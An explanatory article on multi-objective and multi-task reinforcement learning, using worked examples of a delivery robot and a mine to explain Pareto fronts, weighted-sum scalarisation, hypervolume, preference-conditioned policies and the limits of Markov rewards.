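# Single-task, multi-task and multi-objective reinforcement learning: when one shared agent can serve many preferences

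## What does it mean for one agent to serve many preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward (a number that scores what happened), and changes its behaviour to increase its total future reward. Usually a designer defines one reward before training, and the agent becomes good at whatever that reward measures. But people often want several things from the same agent, and not always in the same proportions. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) gives the example of a virtual assistant. A user who asks for a weather report may welcome detail and follow-up questions, while a driver who needs turn-by-turn directions wants the shortest exchange that works.

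One agent could learn both ways of behaving and switch between them on request, or a separate agent could learn each one. Two related fields study this choice. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several rewards to score the same behaviour, while multi-task reinforcement learning trains one agent to do several tasks.

### One reward

Researchers model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. For a robot that delivers parcels around a town, the *state* at each moment covers its position, its remaining charge and the parcels on board. The robot picks an *action*, such as turning left at full speed. A transition function gives the probability of every possible next state (there may be a roadblock round the corner), and a reward function gives the robot's numerical reward for the step. The process is "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the present state and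 action, not on how the robot got there. The definition also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor, written γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards.

A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent receives while following the policy, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. If γ is 0.99, a reward delayed by a hundred steps counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. Chance makes the return vary between runs of the same policy, so policies are judged by their average return. The *value function* gives this average, also called the expected return, for each starting state.

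With a single reward of this kind, some policy is always at least as good as every other from every state, and it needs neither randomness nor any memory beyond the present state. This is roughly how *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) states the standard theorem.

### Several objectives

The robot's owner wants parcels to arrive quickly and the battery to last. One option is to decide in advance how many minutes a unit of charge is worth and combine delivery time and battery use into one number. A multi-objective Markov decision process keeps them separate. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a Markov decision process whose reward function returns a vector with one entry for each objective. The expected return of a policy is then also a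 vector, called its *return vector*.

Suppose the robot has four driving styles, with scores on which higher is better for both objectives:

| Policy | Speed | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 8 | 2 |
| Cruise | 6 | 6 |
| Crawl | 2 | 8 |
| Stop-start | 5 | 4 |

Cruise beats stop-start on both speed and battery, so nobody who cares about those has a reason to choose stop-start. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of return vectors that no other policy dominates, here those of sprint, cruise and crawl. We can't rank these three by their return vectors alone, because switching from one to another improves one objective and worsens the other.

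To choose between these policies, somebody has to supply a *preference*, which is a list of non-negative weights, one per objective, that sum to 1. A *scalarisation* is any rule that turns a return vector into one number, and *linear scalarisation* uses the weighted sum. With equal weights, cruise scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, while sprint and crawl each score 5. With weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on battery, sprint wins with 6.8. Sprint is best when speed has more than two thirds of the weight, crawl is best when it has less than one third, and cruise is best in between. These three policies therefore form a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every linear preference.

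The weights control the robot's behavior only indirectly. Raising the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.6 has no effect on its behavior, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 switches the robot from cruise to sprint. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about a power plant, where doubling the reward for output need not double the output.

### Scoring a whole set of policies

Comparing two agents that each offer several trade-offs requires a measure that applies to sets of policies. The usual one is *hypervolume*, the volume of all points that lie, on every objective, between a reference point and the return vector of at least one policy. The reference point must be worse than every policy on every objective.

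With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area on a graph. If speed is on the horizontal axis, battery is on the vertical, and the reference point is (0, 0), each policy defines a rectangle from the origin to its own point. Crawl's is 2 wide and 8 high, cruise's is 6 by 6, and sprint's is 8 by 2. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. Divided into vertical strips, it is 2 × 8 under crawl, then 4 × 6 under cruise, then 2 × 2 under sprint, for a total of 44. Stop-start adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside cruise's. A new policy at (7, 5) would raise the total to 47.

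The hypervolume means little without its reference point. If that point were moved to (−2, −2), the same three policies would have a hypervolume of 80. The unit is the product of the units of all the objectives, so the numbers also grow with the number of objectives. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports hypervolumes on the order of 10⁵ for a simulated humanoid that trades forward speed against energy use, and 10³¹ for a building's heating system with nine objectives. Hypervolumes can be meaningfully compared only within one environment, using the same reference point and reward scale. A large hypervolume also does not guarantee that the agent responds correctly to the preference it receives.

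### Objectives and tasks

An *objective* is one of several reward signals that score the same behaviour. A *task* is a problem that the agent can tell apart from others and that has its own reward and sometimes its own dynamics. Speed and battery use are objectives for the delivery robot because every trip earns a score for each. If the robot also sweeps floors, sweeping is a separate task, and a morning of it doesn't show how well the robot delivers parcels.

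*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) gives a typical formal version of the multi-task problem. The tasks share states and actions but may differ in starting states, transition probabilities and rewards. The agent identifies its task from a label attached to the state, a string of zeros with a single one in the task's position, and aims to maximise the average return over the tasks. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines tasks more loosely still, counting a change in any part of the decision process as a new task. When a legged robot has to reach different goals in the same setting, only the reward changes. In tabletop manipulation, where an arm may have to push one object or grasp another, the states differ as well.

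The literature uses "multi-objective" inconsistently. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses it for several reward terms within one task. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses it for a collection of tasks that share their dynamics and differ only in reward. This second case is on the border between multi-task and multi-objective learning, because anyone who knows all the reward functions can score a single run on each.

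The distinction affects what a shared agent could achieve even in principle. None of the robot's four policies scores 8 on both speed and battery, and if the physics of its motor causes this, a bigger network will not help. Delivering and sweeping need not conflict in this way. With enough capacity and good enough training, a robot that knows which job it is doing could do each as well as a specialist. Much the same is true once the robot also receives its owner's preference, because each weighting defines its own reward and the preference acts as the task label. The robot still cannot be fast and save battery at the same time, but it can favor whichever one its current owner prefers.

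### Three designs and what they cost

A designer who faces many preferences can fix one scalarisation and train a single policy for it, or train a separate policy, a *specialist*, for each preference or task. A third option is to train one *conditioned policy*, a single network that receives the preference or task label as an input and changes its behaviour accordingly. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-objective methods across deep learning in nearly the same way, into those that produce one balanced model, a finite set of models, or a continuous range of models on demand.

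| Design | Training runs | Stored parameters | When the preference changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed scalarisation | One | One network | Train again |
| Specialists | One for each preference or task | One network for each | Switch to a stored policy, or train another if none fits |
| Conditioned policy | One, spread over many preferences | One network with a few extra inputs | Change the input |

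Agents are ordinarily built with a fixed scalarisation. Yang and colleagues observe that once the weights are constant, the problem becomes a standard Markov decision process and any standard algorithm applies. But one training run is often not enough. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual workflow, in which engineers choose rewards and penalties, train the agent, look at the result, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. This process can stop well short of the best available trade-off. They cite work on a wet clutch, which the controller has to engage quickly without losing much torque. A first study with one scalar reward got acceptable results, and a later study that tried several scalarisations found better policies.

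Preferences can also change over time. Roijers and colleagues imagine a transport authority that weighs commuters' time against pollution, with pollution priced in tradable credits. The price changes daily, and computing a new plan for a complex network every day may be infeasible. Finding a set of policies that covers every price takes more computation, but the authority can do it once, in advance.

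Specialists provide such a set, and the simplest way to get them is to train one for each weighting in turn, but many of these runs can be redundant. With weights in steps of 0.1, the delivery robot would need 11 training runs. Since only three of its policies are ever optimal, at least eight runs would rediscover a policy already found. With the same step size, three objectives would need 66 runs and nine would need 43,758. Adaptive searches do far better than a plain grid, but *PD-MORL* (2022) still lists handling many objectives as a weakness of repeated training.

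Storage grows with the number of separate policies. Ambadkar and colleagues compared their conditioned network with C-MORL, which trains a separate network for each point on the Pareto front, up to 200. On a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, the conditioned model had 23,314 parameters and the separate policies had 3,770,852 in total, about 160 times as many. Across six environments, the ratio ranged from roughly 24 to 190. The saving matters little in practice for networks this small, since the larger collection takes up only 14 megabytes, but the ratio would matter a great deal for a language model with billions of parameters.

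A conditioned policy can also reduce repeated learning. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best policies for two similar preferences often share structure, so training them separately means learning similar behaviour twice. The delivery robot, for example, has to stay upright and find the right door however much its owner cares about saving battery. Training typically gives a conditioned policy a new random preference in each episode. Afterwards, a user can change the weights without retraining, even halfway through an episode.

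Many of these agents consist of two networks. The *actor* takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. The *critic* estimates the expected return, which the algorithm uses to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) describes a conditioned version in which both networks also receive the preference, and the critic outputs one estimate per objective instead of a single number.

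The designs can also be applied to language models through *fine-tuning by reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the parameters of a network already trained to predict text so that its outputs earn more reward. For example, *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one language model as the shared policy for a collection of tasks and trains it to maximize the sum of its expected returns on them.

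Researchers disagree about whether a shared policy performs worse than specialised ones. According to *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024), conditioned policies are more efficient and flexible, but researchers have seen them do worse on any given preference than a policy specialised for it. By contrast, Ambadkar and colleagues report that their single network reached a higher hypervolume than C-MORL's collection of specialists in all six continuous environments they tried. They gave every method a total of five million steps of experience, which the specialists had to split. That is a fair test for a designer with a fixed number of training steps, but it doesn't show how the specialists would have done with five million steps each.

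## When do many tasks or objectives reduce to a single-task problem?

Some problems with many rewards can be rewritten as single-task problems. If the designer fixes the weights on the objectives, the vector of rewards reduces to one number. If the agent receives its task or preference as part of the state, a family of problems becomes one larger problem. Both rewritings are exact under certain conditions, but some things that people want from an agent do not meet those conditions.

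### Fixing the weights

Suppose the delivery robot's owner puts a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on battery. At every step the designer replaces the two rewards with their weighted sum and leaves the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor alone. Because sums and averages are both linear, the weights w can move outside them:

E[Σ γᵗ (w · rₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

The left side is the expected return in the new single-reward problem, and the right side is the weighted sum of the policy's return vector. For example, if sprint earns (5, 0) on one step and (3, 2) on the next, its undiscounted return is (8, 2), and the weighted sum is 6.8. Weighting each step first gives 4 and 2.8, which also total 6.8. The two sides are equal for every policy, so both problems rank all policies identically. So for any fixed weights, some optimal policy needs neither randomness nor memory.

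Conversely, a single-task problem whose reward adds up several hand-weighted terms is a multi-objective problem for which the designer has already picked one preference. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) provides a recent example with language models that search for documents before answering a question. Their reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a measure of retrieval progress, and both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.8 on the answer and 0.2 on retrieval.

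The coefficient can decide which of two attempts counts as better. With a coefficient of 0.25, an attempt with an answer score of 0.6 and full retrieval progress beats one with 0.8 and no progress, by 0.85 to 0.80. With a coefficient of 0.1, it would lose by 0.70 to 0.80. Before training with the combined reward, the researchers checked how several coefficients would reorder 3,840 saved attempts. This check shows how each coefficient ranks the agent's existing behaviour, but they would have to train with each one to learn what behaviour it would produce.

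Designing a reward by trial and error is thus a search through scalarisations, and Hayes and colleagues call this search "semi-blind". They also object that engineers end up guessing someone else's preferences, such as those of the government responsible for a reservoir.

### Adding the task to the state

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) studies families of problems in which a fixed parameter, called the context, determines the rewards and the dynamics. Its example is a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. The site cannot observe a visitor's type and has to infer it from behaviour.

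The agent can also receive the context directly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formally defines a state of the larger problem as a pair (s, c) of the ordinary state s and the context c. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context with probability p(c) and then a starting state, and the context stays fixed until the episode ends. In multi-task learning, c can be the one-hot label that Corrado and colleagues attach to the state, or a learned embedding. In multi-objective learning, c can be the preference w, and the reward in state (s, w) is the weighted sum w · r. Handling every linear preference over the delivery robot's two objectives thus becomes a single-reward problem with one extra number in the state.

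To see why solving the larger problem solves every member of the family, write the policy's score as an average over contexts:

J(π) = Σ p(c) J_c(π(· | ·, c))

The context never changes during an episode, so what the agent does in one context has no effect on its return in another. Each term can therefore reach its own maximum, and a policy that maximises the average maximises every term with p(c) above zero, however small. Such a policy behaves optimally even on a task that makes up only 1 per cent of the episodes.

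That conclusion holds for a policy that can choose its behaviour in each context independently, as a lookup table with a separate entry for every pair (s, c) can. A neural network shares parameters across contexts, so a change that improves its behaviour in one context may worsen it in another, and then the proportions matter. The reduction proves that a common solution exists, but a particular network may be unable to represent it, or training may fail to find it.

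### Why the agent needs the label

Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, left and right. Ann gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, Ben does the opposite, and each of them uses the agent half the time. A policy that isn't told who the user is goes left with some probability q. It earns q from Ann and 1 − q from Ben, so it averages 0.5 whatever q is, and neither a bigger network nor longer training will help. A policy conditioned on the user goes left for Ann and right for Ben, and earns 1 from each. If Ann accounted for 70 per cent of the use, the best policy that isn't told who the user is would always go left. It would earn 1 from Ann and 0 from Ben, for an average of 0.7.

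*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for two contexts. If every state the agent can reach in both contexts has an action that is optimal for both, the two optimal policies can be combined into one that needs no context label. Otherwise, at least one of these states is a *conflict state*, where no action is optimal for both contexts and the agent has to know the context to act optimally.

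Many multi-task agents avoid conflict states because their observations reveal the task. A robot holding a broom in a dirty hall can tell that it should sweep, and an agent that plays two video games can see which one is on the screen. Preferences are harder to infer from observations. An owner in a hurry and an owner who wants to save battery may send the robot out of the same door with the same charge and the same parcel. The robot's camera image is then the same for both owners, so the designer has to supply the preference as an input.

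An agent with memory can sometimes do without the label. If Ann or Ben stays for ten rounds and the agent sees its reward after each, it can guess in the first round, then repeat that choice if it was right or switch if it was wrong, for an average reward of 0.95 per round. This works only if the agent still receives rewards, or some other evidence of what the user wants, after training.

Benjamins and colleagues measured how much agents lose in practice. They trained one agent on 64 versions of CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. Each version had a different pole length, and the agent received no label identifying it. They also trained a specialist for each length. The general agent completed around 40 per cent fewer episodes than the specialists. The missing label and the difficulty of learning 64 versions at once are both possible causes.

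Another of their experiments tests the effect of the task label alone. On a simulated walker in fluids of varying viscosity, agents that received the viscosity as an input learned faster and ended with higher returns than agents that did not. On a pendulum of varying length, adding the length as an input made no meaningful difference to average performance. A label is clearly useful when the same state calls for different actions in different tasks, but in other cases its value has to be tested.

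### What a single reward cannot express

Both rewritings produce a *Markov reward*, a number that depends only on the latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can capture. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a run. For each type, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

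In one of their examples there are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action in exactly one state. Suppose that the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Its return is then a contribution from state 1 plus a contribution from state 2. Let V(a, b) be the return from using action a in state 1 and action b in state 2. Then

V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

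because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both acceptable policies reach the maximum, the right side must equal twice the maximum, which is possible only if both unacceptable policies reach it too. Any reward that makes the two good policies optimal does the same for the bad ones.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves this example with two rewards and a minimum discounted return for each. One reward adds 1 each time the agent uses action 2, and the other subtracts 1. The minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted count of action 2 must lie between 2 and 8. With γ at 0.9, an agent that always uses action 2 has a count of 10, one that never does has 0, and the two acceptable policies have about 5. The minimums are essential because a weighted sum of the two rewards would bring back the original problem.

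Adding information to the state sometimes makes a task expressible as a Markov reward. Abel and colleagues also show that no Markov reward captures "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. If the state also recorded the previous move, the agent could be rewarded for repeating it. These results therefore concern a given description of the environment. With the description fixed, though, the problem is common. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express in nearly all the settings they tried.

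Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the exact condition for multi-objective problems. For any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on the objectives, a single Markov reward with the same states, actions, dynamics and discount factor can produce the same ranking of all policies if and only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on how a group's preferences relate to those of its members.

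The condition excludes several natural rules:

- giving one objective strict priority over another
- maximising the worst-served objective
- counting how many objectives reach a threshold
- maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum

Each can be written as a Markov reward only in degenerate cases, for instance when the same objective is always the worst served.

This result is stronger than it may sound because the reward has to rank every policy correctly. A suitable reward would always exist if it only had to make one chosen policy optimal and that policy used neither randomness nor memory. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the optimum in a complex environment, so the reward also has to order the imperfect policies correctly.

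Suppose the delivery robot's owner judges each driving style by the lower of its two scores. Cruise gets 6, stop-start gets 4, and sprint and crawl get 2 each. A weighted sum can tie sprint with crawl only if the weights are equal, and then both score 5 while stop-start scores 4.5. Equal weights still rank cruise first, but they rank stop-start below sprint and crawl, though the owner prefers it to both. This may not matter to the owner if training reliably finds cruise. If training stalls, sprint may earn a higher reward than stop-start.

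### Average outcomes and single outcomes

When outcomes vary by chance, we must also decide whether to average them before or after applying a non-linear rule. Suppose the robot serves a northern and a southern district, and the city judges it by the number of parcels delivered to the worse-served one. Under one plan, the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose a district and delivers ten parcels there that day. Under another, it splits each day between the districts, loses time crossing town, and delivers four parcels to each.

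| Plan | Average parcels (north, south) | Utility of the expected return | Expected utility of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Split day | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The coin toss is better if residents care about their totals over a year, but much worse if the parcels are meals that people need every day. Hayes and colleagues call the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns, and note that both lead to the same policies when the rule is linear. With equal weights, for example, the coin toss scores 5 and the split day scores 4, whether we average before or after applying the rule.

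The same issue arises with one objective. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average reward, 5.5, but someone whose utility is the square root of the reward would prefer the certain 5, because its utility is 2.24 and the gamble's expected utility is 1.66. They prove that no Markov reward defined on the original states can encode this kind of risk aversion.

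The value of the next reward depends on what has gone before. If the robot has delivered three parcels in the north and four in the south, only another northern parcel helps the worse-served district. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), suggests a way to handle this. It starts from preferences over histories and shows that four standard axioms of rational choice are enough to give each history a utility. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility. In the parcel example, the robot's state would include both daily totals, and it would receive 1 whenever the smaller total rose. Its rewards would then add up to the city's utility for the day.

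A single reward can represent the expected utility of the return if it can depend on the history. In the worst case it needs the entire history, which may be too much for any real agent to store. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a reward that depends only on the latest step. This axiom concerns how preferences change when the same step is added to the front of each history.

The utility of the expected return is a harder case because it conflicts with independence, one of the four axioms. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. A city that judges by averages scores both serving only the north and serving only the south at 0, so it is indifferent between them. By independence, it should also be indifferent between a coin toss over the two districts and always serving the south, but it scores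 the coin toss at 5 and always serving the south at 0. No single reward can reproduce such preferences over all mixtures, even with perfect memory.

### The dispute over scalar reward

These limits bear on the proposal in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The paper cites AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing, and discovered new opening sequences in Go without any separate reward for openings. It suggests that, in a world as rich as ours, even a reward for collecting round pebbles could lead an agent to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

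In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that one reward might suffice for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge. They argue that it does not suffice for intelligence in general, because intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives and a weighted sum of those objectives limits which balances an agent can find.

The expressivity theorems do not settle this dispute. Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal from the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that a single reward can represent every goal. They need only the weaker claim that pursuing some reward in a rich environment would produce the abilities. Their formal definition also lets the environment depend on the whole history, so the proofs about Markov rewards do not directly contradict their statement that a scalar reward can represent attitudes to risk. Preferences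 based on the utility of an average are still a counterexample to the reward hypothesis if they count as goals, but an agent could be intelligent without having them.

The two sides also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues argue that multi-objective learning is a special case of maximising reward, so a solution to the general problem will cover it. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors handle both cases. They add that an agent trained on a single reward has no basis for adapting when its goals change, whereas an agent that has learned about each objective separately can switch almost immediately.

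Adding the preference to the state partly answers this last point, since an agent that receives one number per step can then learn to serve many preferences. But the training system still needs the vector of separate objectives to calculate that number for each new preference.

Perhaps the best defence of scalar reward comes from biology, and Vamplew and colleagues raise it themselves. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, yet it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. An artificial agent that maximises one reward might likewise develop several internal objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and that it would be more practical for designers to build the objectives in. This is a good engineering argument, but in making it they concede that a single reward might be enough in principle.

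Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger case on safety and oversight. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. Separate objectives would make an agent's trade-offs easier to inspect. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that smashes a vase. If the robot uses a single value, its owner can learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate values, the owner might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting a dog by half a percentage point, and could then decide whether the robot had misjudged the risk or had the wrong priorities. However, separate objectives would not help with a harm that nobody thought to list, and Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not guarantee control of a superhuman system.

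Some of the critics have since tried to bring the two fields together. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) put single-objective and multi-objective learning in one framework based on the user's utility. They argue that learning several policies can be useful even with only one reward, because it gives the user more control. For instance, in the choice between a sure 5 and a gamble on 11, an agent could learn both a cautious policy and a bold one and let the user decide.

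## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum of rewards reach?

Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum limits which trade-offs an agent can find. Whether they are right depends on what kind of policy the agent may use. If it may choose actions at random, every trade-off on the Pareto front is optimal for some weights. If it must always take the same action in the same state, some undominated trade-offs may not be optimal for any weights. Even when weights can reach the whole front, trade-offs that the agent's owner sees as very different may have the same weighted sum.

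### The shape of the possible returns

Roijers and colleagues describe a mine whose owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with less of both. To put numbers on this, suppose a day at site A yields 1 tonne of copper, a day at site C yields 1 tonne of zinc, and a day at site B yields 0.4 tonnes of each. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 every day adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Always using the same site therefore gives one of three return vectors, with copper first:

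- A = (10, 0)
- B = (4, 4)
- C = (0, 10)

The owner can also switch between sites, in endlessly many ways. The *occupancy measure* describes them all in the same terms. For each state s and action a, it gives the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes that action in that state:

d(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The mine has only one state, so its occupancy measure is three numbers that add up to 10. If the owner picks site A with probability 0.7 and site C with probability 0.3 each day, the numbers are 7 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. The return on each objective is the sum of each occupancy times its reward,

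Jᵢ(π) = Σ d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a)

which here gives (7, 3). In a problem with many states, a small change to the policy can alter everything that happens afterwards, so the return depends on the action probabilities in a complicated way. But it is always linear in the occupancy measure.

Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. No entry can be negative, and the time spent in each state s′ has to match the arrivals there:

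Σₐ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the last term adds up the discounted arrivals from all states. Any numbers that meet these conditions are the occupancies of some policy. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) recovers that policy by having the agent take each action in a state with probability proportional to the action's occupancy there.

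With finitely many states and actions, the conditions are a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. Their solutions form a *convex polytope*, a flat-sided shape without dents or holes, like a triangle or a cube. Because returns are linear in occupancies, the return vectors of all stochastic policies also form a convex polytope. For the mine, it is the triangle with corners A, B and C.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for episodes of fixed length. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) covers discounted returns, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) covers long-run averages. The last two papers also show that every corner comes from a deterministic policy and that the policies at neighbouring corners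 typically differ in just one state, so an agent can move along the front by changing one decision at a time. In an example from Luo and Pappas, a sensor with limited energy decides when to transmit, and each corner of the front is a policy with a different threshold for transmitting.

The argument uses one occupancy measure for all objectives, so it applies only when they share the same dynamics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers a single policy for several possible models of the environment and treats the return under each model as an objective. In that setting, memoryless policies are guaranteed to attain the whole front only under an additional condition.

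### Why no weight selects B

Suppose the owner has to choose one site and stay there. The possible return vectors are then three isolated points, none of which dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. With weight w on copper, A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w) and B scores 4. For any w, either A or C scores at least 5, so B never has the highest score.

On a graph, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means sliding that line as far outwards as it can go while still touching the set of possible returns. There it can touch A, C or both, but not B, which lies below the line joining A and C. The delivery robot's cruise policy, at (6, 6), was above the line from sprint to crawl, so some weights selected it.

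Even a slight dent in the Pareto front can prevent a weighted sum from selecting a policy. Qiu and colleagues give an example with a single decision, in which three of the available actions have returns of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.3). No action dominates the third, but it never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. It comes closest at equal weights, where it scores 0.475 and the other two score 0.5.

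Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time taken to reach it. They used a version with ten Pareto-optimal treasures, whose returns curve inwards between the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. Training with 11 different weightings found only those two. The hypervolume was still 778 out of a possible 802, even though the other eight treasures were missing.

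### Mixing policies

If the mine's owner tosses a coin each morning to choose between sites A and C, the expected return is (5, 5), which dominates B. Tossing the coin only once, on the first day, gives the same expected return, but the mine then produces either (10, 0) or (0, 10). The standard deviation of the copper total is about 1.1 with a daily toss, compared with 5 with a single toss.

Going to A and C on alternate days, starting with A, requires no coin and gives (5.26, 4.74), which also dominates B. Roijers and colleagues take this method from a 1982 paper by White, who showed that a deterministic policy that keeps track of time can dominate policies that are Pareto optimal among deterministic, memoryless ones. B is therefore on the Pareto front only if the owner rules out both randomness and memory.

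Mixing takes more care when there are several states. Imagine two policies that differ only in what they do at one junction, where the first spends 40 per cent of its time and the second 20 per cent. Choosing between their actions with equal probability would not produce a return halfway between theirs. By a formula from Luo and Pappas, the agent has to take the first policy's action with probability

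(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 2/3

This is the earlier rule for recovering a policy from its occupancies, applied to the average of the two occupancy measures.

Two claims in the literature seem to contradict each other because they make different assumptions about whether solutions can be mixed. Chen and colleagues write that linear scalarisation finds only the convex part of a front, and only the endpoints if the front is concave. Ambadkar and colleagues cite a proof that weights can recover any Pareto-optimal point. The proof is about stochastic policies, whose return vectors form a convex set. Chen and colleagues are writing about optimisation in general, where a designer picks a single solution and cannot assume that a mixture of two is available. The same limit applies to deterministic, memoryless policies, and can apply to a network with too little capacity to represent the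 mixtures.

Qiu and colleagues state that, among stochastic policies, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes the weighted sum of rewards for some strictly positive weights. In the same proposition, they state that among deterministic policies, every policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies may not maximize the sum for any weights.

One of the missing treasures has a discounted value of 6.78 and a time penalty of 7.46. The weighted sum misses it because a mixture of the two extremes does better on average. A submarine that goes for the most valuable treasure on 33 per cent of its trips and the nearest on the rest would average the same value with a penalty of only 3.51.

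As with the parcels for two districts, whether that justifies ignoring the treasure depends on whether averages are what matter. Roijers and colleagues note that it may be unethical to choose a patient's treatment by tossing a coin. They also conclude that, when users judge policies by their expected returns, a full Pareto front of policies is necessary only if the scalarisation may be non-linear and the policies must be deterministic. Otherwise a convex coverage set is enough, with mixtures where needed.

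### Ties along a flat edge

A trade-off can maximize a weighted sum even though no weights select it alone. Suppose the mine's owner wants (7, 3), which is Pareto optimal because it lies on the edge between A and C. With equal weights, it gets the highest possible score, but so does every other mixture of A and C, because copper and zinc add up to 10 in all of them. With any more weight on copper, A alone is best, and with any less, C alone is best.

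In finite problems generally, almost every choice of weights has a single corner as its best point, and random sampling will practically never hit the weights that produce ties. At a tie, a standard algorithm can return any of the tied policies, and usually returns a deterministic one. An owner who gradually moves the weight on copper from 0.4 to 0.6 will therefore see the mine jump from all zinc to all copper. Li and colleagues add that methods that sample weights can fail to reconstruct the front's edges and faces, and that with three or more objectives, working out the full front from its corners alone takes considerable further effort.

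The copper weight at which the jump happens depends on the units. If the owner measured copper in units of 100 kilograms, A would become (100, 0), and the tie would move from a copper weight of 1/2 to 1/11. Equal weights would then select A. Li and colleagues warn that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even with a small weight.

### Weighting the shortfalls

*Tchebycheff scalarisation* replaces the sum with a maximum. The designer picks an ideal point z, usually the best value that each objective could reach by itself, and gives each objective a weight λᵢ. The agent then minimises its largest weighted shortfall:

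maxᵢ λᵢ (zᵢ − Jᵢ(π))

The ideal point for the mine is (10, 10), which no policy attains. The table compares this rule with weighted sums.

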